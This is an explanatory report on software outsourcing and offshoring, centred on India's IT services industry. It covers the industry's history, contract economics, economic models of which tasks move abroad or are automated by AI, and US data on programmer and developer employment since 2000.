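# Offshoring, Automation and AI in Software Outsourcing: Which Work Is Replaced and How Outsourced Developers Fare

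## What is software outsourcing, and how does it make money?

Software outsourcing means paying another firm or a freelancer, who may be in the same city, to write, test, run or repair software instead of having employees do it. Offshoring means moving the work to another country, which a company can do without an outside supplier, for example by opening its own office in Bangalore. The two often go together because clients have mostly used foreign suppliers for their lower wages. The industry calls the profit or saving from wage differences between countries for the same work "labour arbitrage". India is the largest offshore supplier and the most studied.

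### Three ways to buy the work

IT services firms build, test and maintain software for other companies. Some, such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys and Wipro, are Indian. Accenture and IBM are based elsewhere but run large operations in India and bid for similar contracts. The firm recruits, trains and pays the engineers. The client gets a team quickly and can shrink it later without laying off its own staff.

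A global capability centre (GCC) is an offshore office that the client itself owns. The American chipmaker Texas Instruments opened an early one in India in 1985. *Implications of Globalization for Software Engineering* (Dossani and Kenney, 2008) describes several later cases. Agilent, which makes test and measurement equipment, chose in 2001 to keep most of its Indian work in-house because it worried about intellectual property and control. Its Indian staff began with parts lists and data entry, and by 2005 they shared the development of Agilent's chip-design software with American colleagues. Smaller companies often hired an Indian supplier first and set up their own office after the arrangement disappointed them. Tensilica, a Silicon Valley start-up, found recruiting much easier after the switch because some good engineers had refused to work for an outsourcer.

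In the industry's early decades these centres did little harm to Indian suppliers. They worked only for their parent companies, so they competed with Indian firms for programmers but not for projects (Athreye, 2003). That has probably changed. Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026) reports that the ratio of the ten largest listed Indian IT firms' sales to the country's software services exports fell from 71.9% in the year to March 2018 to 45.8% in the year to March 2026. One analyst quoted in the article blames the centres. The ratio doesn't prove this, because the exports also include what foreign suppliers such as Accenture sell from India, but it does show that the listed firms' sales haven't kept up with the growth in exports.

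Freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr are the remaining channel. A client posts a job, freelancers in any country bid for it, and the platform handles the payment and keeps a commission. Jobs are usually small and short, and freelancers are not paid for the time between them.

### Why programming moved first

Most services are hard to sell across a border because buyer and seller have to meet. This was also true of software in the early 1970s, when a program ran on only one manufacturer's machine and the programmer had to work at that machine. Selling software from India was even harder because a 1973 law capped foreign ownership of companies at 40%, IBM left the country, and the import tariff on hardware reached 135%. Indian firms therefore sent programmers to their clients. In 1974 the American computer maker Burroughs asked TCS, its Indian sales agent, to supply programmers to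 install system software for a client in the United States. Other Indian firms copied the idea, which became known by the unflattering name "body shopping", and for about a decade the industry did little except recruit engineers and send them abroad.

Dossani and Kenney locate the turning point in the 1980s, when the industry adopted the Unix operating system, the C programming language and the workstation, a powerful desktop computer. A supplier could now write programs on any maker's workstation for a client whose mainframe came from another company. An architect near the client could now also specify what the system had to do and leave someone else to write the program. Dossani (2005), in *Origins and Growth of the Software Industry in India*, adds that once the overseas designer had specified the system fully, the programmer didn't need to know the hardware or the client's industry. TCS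 built a business on this division of work, with its programmers writing the code in India while foreign partners kept the design and the contact with the client.

The technology explains why coding moved abroad and design stayed, but not why the work went to India. That is harder to explain because the Indian government changed its policy at almost the same time. From 1984 it cut import tariffs on computers and software to 60%, let software exporters borrow from banks and allowed foreign firms to open wholly owned export units. Dossani gives most of the credit to Indian entrepreneurs and disputes accounts that credit the state, though he accepts that the industry could not have matured without the reforms. Ireland and Israel also had English speakers and low costs, but they had sought multinationals early, and their industries developed around software products.

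The Indian software industry moved its work home slowly, with the share of its workforce based in India rising from 10% in 1988 to 41% in 2000 and 71% in 2004. Satellite links helped the move. According to Rediff, an Indian news site, staff still flew out to learn what a client needed and again to install the finished software, but they could do everything in between at home, where foreign employers found it harder to poach them.

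The Year 2000 repairs came next. Many old programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900, so programmers had to find the dates in the code, correct them and test the result. Much of that code was in Cobol, an old language that American colleges had largely dropped but most Indian programmers had learnt, according to Live History India's *India's Software Revolution*. *Global Body Shopping*, a study of the agents who placed Indian programmers abroad, describes an Australian recruiter that opened a Bangalore office in 1997 to find Year 2000 staff and closed it in 1999 as demand faded. The repairs introduced many Western companies to Indian suppliers, but they can't have been the main source of the industry's growth, because its exports more than doubled between 2000 and 2004, from $5.3 billion to $12.2 billion.

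Few outsourced developers now need to travel to their clients. In 2024-25, work done away from the client's site made up 90.7% of the value of India's software exports, according to the Reserve Bank of India's annual survey of software exporters.

### What the suppliers do

Dossani and Kenney divided the world's 2003 spending on software services by type of work and listed India's share of each type alongside the US hourly wage for that work.

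| Type of work | World spending ($ billion) | India's share | US wage per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting and system design | 41.5 | under 1% | $80–120 |
| Writing application programs | 18.4 | 16.4% | $25 |
| Installing and supporting hardware and software | 91.7 | under 1% | $18–25 |
| Fitting applications, tools and operating systems together | 62.4 | under 1% | $40 |
| Managed services (running a client's systems) | 124.9 | 1.6% | $60–120 |
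| Training | 18.5 | 0% | $40 |

Which work moved offshore depended on whether it could be done away from the client, as well as on the wage gap. Consulting cost the most per hour, but it stayed because consultants have to sit with clients to find out what they want. Installation also stayed, although it paid no better than programming, because at that time somebody had to be on site. India's large share was in programming, the one activity that a client could hand over as a document.

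The range has widened since then, and a large contract now usually bundles several kinds of work. In new development, senior engineers agree on the design with the client and divide it into pieces, and juniors write individual screens or modules from the description. Application maintenance keeps existing programs usable for years, for example by fixing bugs or adapting a payroll system to a new tax rule. Juniors make small fixes and write documentation, while someone who knows an old system's history handles changes that affect many parts of it. Beginners traditionally start in testing, where they write test cases from the specification, run them and log any differences from the expected results.

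Infrastructure work covers servers, networks, databases and cloud accounts. Juniors watch the monitoring screens and install routine updates, while seniors plan migrations and deal with serious failures. Helpdesk work is called L1/L2 support, meaning first- and second-line support, and its staff fix known faults by following written procedures. First-line staff log the complaint and try the standard remedy, such as a password reset. If that fails, second-line staff follow longer instructions. Faults with no written procedure go to an engineer who can change the code.

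Many of the industry's juniors are freshers, the Indian term for new graduates in their first job. Suppliers train them for some months, then give them the tasks with the clearest instructions. Business Standard's *The great IT reset* (2026) describes testing, documentation, analysis and routine maintenance as the work that sustains thousands of billable positions.

### How a contract earns its margin

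Under time-and-materials pricing, the client pays for the hours or people supplied, whatever they produce. The alternative suppliers now talk about most is outcome-based pricing, in which the client pays for a delivered result, however long it takes.

In a hypothetical contract, an American insurer hires an Indian supplier to maintain its claims system with a team of twenty. The supplier bills 1,800 hours a year for each person, at $20 an hour for juniors, $30 for seniors and $90 for the one manager who works at the insurer's office.

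| | People | Client pays, per person | Pay and benefits, per person | Left for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors in India | 14 | $36,000 | $12,000 | $336,000 |
| Seniors in India | 5 | $54,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Manager in the US | 1 | $162,000 | $130,000 | $32,000 |
| Team total | 20 | $936,000 | $448,000 | $488,000 |

Suppose the supplier spends another $300,000 on offices, training, sales and staff waiting for a project. It then keeps $188,000, or 20% of the price. If the insurer would otherwise employ twenty people at home for $120,000 each, it pays $936,000 instead of $2.4 million. The insurer's saving and the supplier's profit both come from the wage gap between the two countries.

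Offshoring saves less than a comparison of wages suggests. Broadcom's Indian office, which included some highly paid staff who had returned from America, cost about a third as much as its American operations. But coordination was surprisingly expensive in all the cases Dossani and Kenney studied. Tensilica stopped an experiment with offshore quality assurance because it took too much of its American managers' time.

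In the example team, the mix of juniors and seniors matters as much to profit as the wage gap. Juniors do the cheapest work but supply 69% of what is left after wages. A team with many low-paid juniors under a few seniors is called a staff pyramid, and the supplier has to keep rebuilding it as juniors gain experience. Suppose five of the fourteen juniors move up to senior pay while the insurer still pays $20 an hour for them. Wages rise by $90,000 and profit falls to $98,000, about 10% of the price. The supplier usually moves those five to a new contract at senior rates and replaces them with freshers. That works only if the supplier has a new contract, which will need juniors of its own.

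Competition holds rates down and each employee can work only so many hours a year, so outsourcing firms raise revenue mainly by hiring. According to Dossani and Kenney's figures, Indian software exports grew about 3,000-fold between 1980 and 2004, from $4 million to $12.2 billion, while the workforce grew about 1,400-fold, from 250 people to 345,000. Exports per employee little more than doubled, from $16,000 to about $35,000. US consumer prices rose by about as much over the same years, so after inflation nearly all of the growth came from adding people.

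Time-and-materials pricing also gives the supplier little reason to work faster. If the example team did the job in 10% fewer hours, the insurer's bill would fall by $93,600, and the supplier's profit would halve unless it could quickly move the idle staff to other work. AI coding tools have turned this old problem into a dispute over who keeps the savings.

### How large the industry is

Nasscom, the trade association for India's tech industry, estimates the industry's revenue at $315 billion for FY26, the financial year that ended in March 2026. Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) splits this into $149 billion for IT services, $63 billion for engineering and research, $59 billion for back-office work such as accounts and customer service, $23 billion for software products and $21 billion for hardware. The industry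 employs 5.95 million people, according to News Arena India's report of the same review. That number includes call-centre staff, so it overstates how many people work on software.

Exports make up most of the revenue, though estimates of their value differ. Nasscom puts them at $246 billion. In the central bank's survey for the same year, they were $221.4 billion (Business Standard, *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 billion in 2025-26*, 2026), or $239.3 billion including sales by Indian companies' foreign affiliates (IANS, *India's IT software exports rise 9.5 pc to cross $239 bn*, 2026). In the previous year's survey, the United States bought 52.9% of exports and Europe 32.8%.

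*India's Technology Services* (2026), a report by the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, puts the industry at about 7% of India's GDP and nearly 20% of a $1.3 trillion world market. The 20% is too high because it is based on revenue of $265 billion, of which a footnote attributes only about $190 billion to technology services and back-office work, which would make the share closer to 15%.

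Software industries in other countries made their money differently. In 2005, by Dossani and Kenney's count, China's industry sold $15 billion of software and exported only $2 billion of it, while India's exported $17.1 billion out of $22.3 billion. Ireland reported exports of $18.6 billion with 24,000 workers, compared with India's 513,000. Most of those exports were American companies' software, adapted in Ireland for European customers, and one researcher whom Dossani and Kenney cite thinks transfers within the country inflated the Irish total about threefold. Even after that correction, an Irish software worker brought in several times as much export revenue as an Indian one, because Ireland mainly sold copies of finished products, while India sold its workers' time.

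## Why might work sent abroad be the next to be automated?

An American insurer that wants a programmer in India to add a screen to its claims system can't explain the job in person. Its staff have to write down what the screen should do and choose the tests that will show whether it works. The insurer could then give the job to anyone. If a machine can follow the instructions and pass the tests for less money, the insurer has already done much of the work needed to replace the programmer.

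A codifiable task is one that a client can specify in writing well enough for someone else to do it and for the client to check the result. The argument is that companies sent these tasks abroad first because they are the easiest to do from a distance. They are also the easiest to automate, so automation should reach offshore workers before it reaches their colleagues near the client.

### From written rules to written requests

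Economists developed the two halves of the argument separately. On automation, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Watching the temperature of a steel finishing line was routine. Driving through city traffic or reading a scrawled cheque was not, because nobody could write out the rules. The economists quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell" to explain why.

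They tested the idea on American jobs from 1960 to 1998 by combining census and survey data with official descriptions of what each occupation requires. Routine work began to shrink in the 1970s, mainly in industries that were adopting computers quickly. In the 1960s, before computers spread, the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. That timing is good evidence that computers caused the change, though the study had no similar economy without computers for comparison. They estimate that changes in tasks explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

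*Trading Tasks* (Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006), the standard reference on offshoring, published in the American Economic Review in 2008, reviews several explanations of why some tasks move more easily than others. Levy and Murnane argued that routine tasks move easily because the two sides can exchange the necessary information with fewer misunderstandings. Leamer and Storper added that headquarters can more easily check whether a distant worker followed written steps. Alan Blinder instead distinguished work that needs physical contact from work whose output can be sent from a distance.

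There is some evidence that routine work moved to developing countries, but its automation there remains a risk. *Exposure to Routinization and Offshoring* covers about 85 countries since 1990 and measures how much of each country's work could be displaced by information technology. Developing countries started with much less of this work than rich ones, and their exposure rose as trade globalised. There was little sign that the middle of the labour market was hollowing out in developing countries, as it had in many rich ones.

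One reason for the delay is that people needed much less instruction than computers did. In 2003 a computer could not read a handwritten cheque by following explicit rules, but a clerk abroad could read one from a scanned image after a one-line instruction. A programmer who reads "add a field for the policy number" knows from experience where the field should go and what to do if a customer leaves it blank. Specifications that were clear enough for an Indian programmer were far too vague for the software of the time. The offshore industry could therefore grow for decades on work that could be specified well enough for people but not for machines.

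Large language models removed much of that difference. They accept instructions in ordinary language and fill the gaps with patterns learned from examples, so a specification written for a programmer will often work for an AI system too. This is the best reason to expect offshore programming to be automated next.

AI that learns from examples also weakens the argument that offshore work is easier to automate because it has already been specified, since such AI doesn't need a complete specification. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) classifies AI as technology that automates mental work relying on unwritten know-how, whereas ordinary business software automates codifiable work. If this is right, tasks that stayed at home because nobody could specify them are no longer protected from automation, and having been specified no longer sets offshore work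 apart.

This objection applies less to the need for a checkable result. A client can still sensibly delegate work only if it can tell good work from bad, whether a person in Bangalore or a program does it. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, similarly expects AI to take over fastest in jobs made of clean, verifiable tasks, according to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of an online talk. Offshore suppliers have had to work on such tasks more than most employees because their clients approve the results from a distance.

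### The trade-in-tasks model

Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg start from the idea that companies in different countries work on the same product, so countries trade tasks as well as finished goods. Their model orders a product's tasks from easiest to hardest to do abroad. A task that takes one hour at home takes β × t(i) hours abroad. The term t(i) measures how hard task i is to do at a distance, and β is the same for every task and falls when communication improves.

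A company sends a task abroad if the lower wage outweighs the extra hours. With W for the home wage and F for the foreign wage, the last task worth sending, task I, satisfies

W = β × t(I) × F.

If programmers cost $100 an hour at home and $30 abroad, a company will send any task that takes up to 3.3 times as long abroad as at home. If better communication then halves β, and with it the time each task takes abroad, tasks that used to take up to 6.7 times as long become worth sending.

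In the model's best-known result, cheaper offshoring can raise the pay of the home workers who stay, even though some of their tasks are moving abroad. It saves money on the tasks a company has already moved as well as those it has just moved, and the saving on the earlier tasks works like a rise in these workers' productivity. In the simplest version, suppose a fifth of these tasks are already abroad and take on average 80% as long as the last one sent. A 10% fall in β then raises the home wage by about 2%. But displaced workers have to find other work, and the price of goods that use a lot of their labour may fall. These two effects can outweigh the gain, which is zero if no tasks are abroad to begin with.

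The model contains no machines. Its companies choose only between workers in two places, so the argument about automation needs a third option.

### Home, abroad or AI

Suppose a task takes h hours. Sending it abroad adds a fixed hand-off cost, k, for writing the specification, answering questions and accepting the delivery. AI costs a small amount, a, but a person at home or abroad must spend v hours checking its work. In the example below, the task takes 10 hours, labour costs $100 an hour at home and $30 an hour abroad, the hand-off costs $150, and AI costs $20.

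| Who does the work | Cost | With 2 hours of checking | With 6 hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home programmer | W × h | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Offshore programmer | F × h + k | $450 | $450 |
| AI, with a checker at home | a + W × v | $220 | $620 |
| AI, with a checker abroad | a + F × v + k | $230 | $350 |

If the AI's work needs two hours of checking, the client saves $10 by keeping everything at home, but if it needs six, the client saves $270 by sending the task abroad. The two options cost the same when the checking time, v, equals k divided by the wage gap, which here is 150/70, or about 2.1 hours.

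The price of AI doesn't affect that calculation because the client pays it whether the work is done at home or abroad. Cheaper AI therefore doesn't bring work home unless it also needs less checking. The 2.1-hour threshold applied before AI as well, since a shorter task was never worth the $150 cost of handing it off. AI can bring work home by cutting the human work in a ten-hour task to two hours, which is below the threshold.

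Those hours include more than reading the finished code. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, describes Annie Vella's research on how 158 professional software engineers used AI. The engineers reported moving from creating towards verifying, though this verifying differed from ordinary reviewing and testing. Vella calls it "supervisory engineering work", which includes directing the AI, judging its output and correcting its mistakes.

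Offshore workers can lose even when the work stays abroad. If checking takes six hours, the supplier keeps the task, but its paid hours fall from ten to six. If checking takes two hours, the supplier loses at least eight of the ten, wherever the checking is done. The formula doesn't account for whether clients order enough extra software to make up for the lost hours.

The prediction that work will come home depends heavily on treating the hand-off as a fixed cost. In Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's model, the cost of distance instead grows with the hours worked. If the same $150 were a 50% surcharge on offshore labour, a foreign checker would cost $45 an hour against $100 at home, and offshore checking would be cheaper however short the job. Real hand-offs probably involve both kinds of cost, since explaining a task takes about as long whether it is big or small, while misunderstandings accumulate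 as the work goes on.

Clients can also spread the fixed cost of a hand-off over several tasks. With ten small tasks, each carries $15, and the threshold falls from 2.1 hours to about 13 minutes. Long maintenance contracts work roughly like this because the supplier's team already knows the system. The formula therefore suggests that AI will bring back small one-off jobs well before it brings back the maintenance of a payroll system that the same Indian team has looked after for years.

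### AI could also make offshore workers more useful

The example so far has kept the hand-off cost at $150, but AI can lower that too. An offshore programmer can use it to write clearer English, summarise a call with the client or explain unfamiliar code. If the hand-off cost falls to $50, using AI with two hours of checking costs $130 abroad and $220 at home, and the threshold drops to 0.7 hours. In the trade-in-tasks model, this is a fall in β, which sends more tasks abroad.

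*The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) is a speculative paper in which AI may reduce trade frictions, but may also turn offshoring into onshoring as it replaces more workers. Choosing between these predictions requires a theory of which workers AI replaces and which it helps.

Ide and Talamàs, of the Spanish business school IESE, have built such a model. Everyone in it has one unit of time and a certain amount of knowledge. Each piece of work brings a problem of unpredictable difficulty, and the person doing it either knows enough to solve the problem or asks someone more knowledgeable for help, which uses the helper's time. Less knowledgeable people therefore become "workers" who do routine work, and more knowledgeable people become "solvers" who handle the exceptions. A software supplier's juniors and seniors fit this description fairly well.

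AI enters the model as a large number of identical agents with the same knowledge, whereas offshoring adds a large foreign workforce of people with very different experience. If the agents know about as much as the workers ("basic" AI), they compete with the least knowledgeable people, while the best solvers switch to supervising AI. If they know as much as the solvers ("advanced" AI), the least knowledgeable people gain because they can now get help cheaply. In both cases, people whose knowledge matches the AI's lose. In software, these would have been testers or junior coders at first, and would be more senior engineers as AI improves.

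AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable workers most, since it solves their hard problems and can't take their jobs, while AI that can do the work alone mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. Ide and Talamàs point out that the studies in which AI helped novices most looked at advisory tools, and warn that the results may not extend to autonomous systems. The coordination argument was most convincing when AI tools mainly advised, because a junior in India with a good AI adviser became a closer substitute for a senior at home. It is weaker when an AI agent can do the junior's whole task, because the client then doesn't need the junior.

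In *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) apply their model to trade. They divide the world into an advanced economy, which specialises in solving problems, and an emerging economy, which specialises in routine work, and assume that all the computing power is in the advanced economy. In the model, basic AI lowers the advanced economy's net exports of problem-solving and could reverse the pre-AI pattern of trade, while sophisticated AI raises those exports and reinforces the pattern.

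According to *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?*, the school's own summary in IESE Insight, basic AI lets firms in the emerging economy use agents as additional routine workers, and their most able people move up into problem-solving. Sophisticated AI gives the advanced economy many more problem-solvers, human and artificial, which increases demand for routine work done abroad.

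Applied to software, this means that moderately capable AI could let Indian firms sell more design work to American clients, while very capable AI would keep India doing routine work for American experts and their machines. This contradicts the common assumption that every improvement in AI brings more offshore work home. Two features of the model limit these conclusions. First, everyone in the model finds productive work, so it can show what a country specialises in but not how many programmers lose their jobs. Second, whether an AI counts as basic or advanced depends on the people already doing the work. Ide and Talamàs note that the same system could be basic in a rich country, where it takes more knowledge to become a solver, and advanced in a poorer one.

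### Tasks that separate from the job

Both the cost formula and the trade model assume a company can move tasks freely. But moving a task may be expensive, and *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) centres its theory on that expense. Employers pay for jobs, which bundle several tasks together. In the paper's model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help a worker with one of them or do it alone while a person does the other.

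A job is a weak bundle if its two tasks can be separated at little cost. AI then takes over one task, the job narrows, and workers lose out if customers don't buy much more when the price falls. If separating the tasks is expensive, the job is a strong bundle, and AI makes the worker better at the whole job without taking over any part of it.

*The task is not the job*, an article in Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, describes three things that hold a bundle of tasks together. Some work is unpredictable, so nobody can sort it in advance into an easy part for AI and a hard part for people. Some tasks improve each other, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. When several contributions produce one result, it is hard to know who caused a failure, so clients want a person who will answer for all of it.

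Garicano's examples are mostly historical. Booking flights turned out to be easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's job, and American travel agencies now employ more than 60% fewer people than at their dot-com peak. The agents who stayed sell advice and planning, and their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Accountants are the opposite case. A 2013 study estimated a 94% probability that their work would be automated, but the United States still has about 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and official projections show further growth. These examples illustrate the theory but can't test it, because Garicano could classify the jobs after seeing what happened to them.

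Outsourced programming is a harder test of the theory because clients who bought code written to a specification had split coding from design long before generative AI appeared. The Financial Times, quoted in That AI Thing's *weekend ai reads for 2026-04-17* (2026), puts contractors and junior hires who write code to order among the weak bundles, and senior developers among the strong ones. Gans (2026) concludes in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that the forces that protect the top job can also eliminate the less expert role that used to do the automated task, a pattern that closely fits the staff pyramid.

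Other offshore work is harder to separate. A senior engineer who has maintained an old banking system for ten years knows things about it that nobody has written down. First-line support staff follow written procedures, but their work is also hard to separate because a call about a password sometimes turns out to concern a serious fault. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu saw this problem at a large customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own AI model for two years. A senior manager there told him that splitting delicate conversations from routine ones would require constant switching between AI and people, and that "the coordination cost would be too high".

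The order of the steps also matters. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. A step can then go to someone other than whoever is relatively best at it, contrary to comparative advantage, probably because a person in the middle would break the chain. If AI writes the code and fixes the bugs, a company may also want AI to do the testing in between, even if an offshore tester would do it better.

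This makes the coordination argument less reassuring for offshore workers. Garicano told Markus' Academy that the real threat to workers is unbundling, because AI takes over more of a job's tasks when coordination becomes easier. A tool that makes it easier to explain a task to someone in Bangalore probably also makes it easier to explain it to an AI agent.

### Observations that would separate the predictions

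| What to measure | Checkable work goes to AI first | AI makes distance cheaper | Job boundaries decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of programming hours worked abroad | Falls | Rises | Changes little among similar jobs |
| Juniors who code to a specification | Offshore juniors lose most | Juniors in rich countries lose most | Both lose about equally |
| Small one-off jobs | Come home | Go abroad more often | Go to AI wherever the worker lives |

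The first row uses a share because the number of offshore programmers could fall under all three theories. In the example with six hours of checking, offshore hours fall by 40% even though the whole task stays abroad. A drop in Indian headcount would therefore show that AI saves labour, but not that work is returning to rich countries.

Testing the second row requires comparing people who do the same kind of work in different places. Offshore suppliers employ many juniors on well-specified tasks, so they could lose more jobs than their clients do just because of that mix of work. To show that distance itself matters, a researcher would have to compare juniors in Chicago and Bangalore who both write code to specification, and see whether firms that adopt AI cut jobs in one place sooner than in the other.

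Ide and Talamàs offer a test based on what each country sells. If AI is basic in their sense, India's software exports should shift from coding and testing towards design, and the United States' net exports of problem-solving should fall. If AI is sophisticated, both changes should go the other way. Export totals can't distinguish the two cases, because revenue may rise or fall in either.

Remote work makes all these comparisons harder. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* describes research finding that the occupations people can do from home are largely the ones most exposed to generative AI, and that software development ranks high on both measures. A one-standard-deviation rise in either measure goes with a fall of 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. Companies can often send abroad the jobs that people can do from home,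 so a fall in junior hiring in a rich country could come from AI, offshoring or both. A company that let its programmers work remotely in 2021 but gave them AI agents only in 2025 would provide a cleaner comparison, because the agents could not have caused it to move hiring abroad in between.

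## What happened to programmers in rich countries when coding moved abroad?

In the early 2000s, American companies gained access to many programmers abroad who could work from a written specification for a fraction of American pay. This is the closest precedent for AI coding tools, and it caused similar alarm. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, recalled in Communications of the ACM that the political debate included attacks on "Benedict Arnold CEOs", named after the American general who defected to the British, and that parents and students became convinced the field had no future. Enrolments in computing degrees, which had already fallen after the dot-com crash, fell again.

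### How many jobs could leave

The best-known forecasts came from the Princeton economist Alan Blinder, who guessed in 2006 that 42 to 56 million American jobs, or 30% to 40% of the total, could in principle move abroad. He had sorted jobs only by industry, so in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, Blinder (2007) sorted them by occupation. He and an assistant read official descriptions of 817 occupations and scored each from 0 to 100. They asked whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States and, if not, whether the worker had to be close to colleagues. Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of jobs, depending on the cutoff score, were "offshorable", meaning that someone abroad could do them within a decade or two. He expected companies to move only a fraction of these.

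Blinder scored jobs by how easily they could move abroad. Computer programmers scored 100, the same as data-entry clerks. Systems analysts scored 93 and software engineers 74, slightly above the 68 he gave a standard factory job. By his estimate, design work could also move abroad, though less easily than coding.

Blinder scored the occupations by judgement. A human resources professional he hired to score them independently agreed with him on whether a job could move at all in 587 of 799 cases, or 73%. Other estimates ranged from 11% to 38%, largely because they counted different things. Ashok Bardhan and Cynthia Kroll got 11% by including only occupations where companies had already begun offshoring or planned to. Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer got 38% by treating an occupation as tradable if its workers clustered in a few parts of the country, a method that rated lawyers 96% tradable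 and data-entry clerks 7%. Forrester Research, a consultancy, forecast how many jobs would move, not how many could, and expected 3.4 million service jobs to leave by 2015, under 3% of the workforce.

In *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (2009, published in a journal in 2013), Blinder and Krueger replaced one economist's judgement with a household survey. They used workers' own answers and assessments by professional coders, who are trained to classify survey responses, and every measure put the share of jobs that could be offshored at roughly 25%. Routine work was no more offshorable than other work. This weakens the theory that companies send codifiable tasks abroad first but doesn't refute it, because a company that could send either kind of work would probably still begin with whatever it can explain most easily.

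### What later assessments found

Blinder had noticed that his scores were unrelated to the government's job projections, and suggested that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than officials expected. A decade later, Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's scores to census data on 414 occupations and found no relationship between offshoring risk and job growth. The occupations at most risk had instead seen the biggest rise in Americans working from home.

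Ozimek worked for Upwork, which profits from remote work, but his data were public and the result held across several versions of the analysis. Even so, an occupation might have grown even faster if none of its work had gone abroad, and a result about 414 occupations can hide a heavy loss in one of them.

In 2004 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, set up a task force on software offshoring. Its report, *Globalization and Offshoring of Software*, edited by Aspray, Mayadas and Vardi, appeared in February 2006. According to Salon (2006), official figures in its first chapter showed 3,081,680 IT jobs in the United States in May 2004, 17% more than in 1999. The exceptions were database administrators and computer programmers, whose numbers had fallen well below their dot-com peak.

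### Programmers and developers since 2000

American statistics count programmers and software developers separately. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*, a guide to the occupation, programmers turn other people's designs into instructions that a computer can follow. Software developers, whom the Bureau used to call software engineers, find out what users need and design the program, and some also write the code.

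The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts both in a survey of employers. The figures below run from its *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* to May 2025, the latest count. The 2004 row uses the numbers in Blinder's paper, which probably come from slightly later in the survey cycle, since the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* instead lists 412,090 programmers.

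| Year | Programmers | Software engineers or developers | Both | Programmers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 530,730 | 639,250 | 1,169,980 | 45% |
| 2003 | 431,640 | 677,900 | 1,109,540 | 39% |
| 2004 | 389,090 | 776,700 | 1,165,790 | 33% |
| 2025 | 92,230 | 1,687,890 | 1,780,120 | 5% |

Between 2000 and 2004, programmers lost about 142,000 jobs and software engineers gained about 137,000, so their combined number hardly changed. Over the full 25 years, the number of programmers fell by 83% while the number of developers rose by 164%, though the two groups often worked in the same offices. These changes are much larger than any in the economy-wide studies.

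### How far the definitions distort the series

Part of the fall in programmer jobs comes from a change in how the Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies them. In the 2000s, its definition of a programmer included people who program websites (*Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*). Web developers now have their own category, with 70,190 jobs (*Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). Counting all of them as programmers would still leave a fall of 69%.

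Job titles are a bigger problem. Many people both design and code, and employers can call them programmers, developers or something else. An older edition of the Bureau's handbook lists "programmer-analysts", who did both jobs, under systems analysts. If a company renames its programmers "developers" and lets them talk to users, one occupation shrinks and the other grows, though nobody has lost a job.

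According to FRED's *Employed full time*, which draws on a household survey, the number of full-time employees working as programmers fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 352,000 in 2025, a drop of 49%. The household survey asks people about their own work, whereas the employer survey relies on companies' records, and the two differ on when the jobs were lost. In the employer survey, more than two-thirds of the loss came after May 2007, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics still counted 394,710 programmers. In the household survey, more than half of the loss had come by 2003, and the number of programmers stayed close to 430,000 from 2009 to 2022.

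The late collapse in programmer numbers in the employer survey therefore looks largely like relabelling. In May 2017 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 98,900 programmers in the computer services industry alone, more than it now counts in the whole economy. The government revised its occupational classification in 2018. The Bureau also pools three years of employers' responses for each estimate, so the dates in the series are approximate.

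Even if every missing programmer was only relabelled as a developer, the profession still grew and the gloomy forecasts were still wrong. The two occupations together have gained 610,000 jobs since 2000, a rise of 52%. The official classification didn't change between 2000 and 2004, so only employers' choice of job titles could have distorted the shift from programmers to developers in those years.

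### The crash, the tools and the move abroad

The year 2000 is a poor starting point for comparison because it was the peak of a boom. Employment in American computer services had nearly doubled over the previous five years, growing by 13.6% a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Slowdown in computer-services employment growth* (2002). Professional IT jobs then fell by 5.0% between 2000 and 2002, compared with 1.7% for all jobs. An analysis in the archive of the Computing Research Association lists the likely causes as the dot-com bust, the end of Year 2000 repairs, the September 11 attacks, lower corporate spending on IT, the 2001 recession, rising productivity and offshoring. It treats how much each contributed as uncertain.

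The timing suggests that the crash did much of the early damage. In the employer survey, programmers lost 99,000 jobs between 2000 and May 2003 but only another 37,000 in the following four years, while India's industry kept growing. In the household survey, their number rose from 492,000 in 2003 to 540,000 in 2006. If offshoring had been the main cause, the losses should have sped up as exports grew. But a general crash should soon have hurt software engineers too. By 2003 there were 6% more of them than in 2000 and 19% fewer programmers, so something besides the crash was reducing coding jobs in particular.

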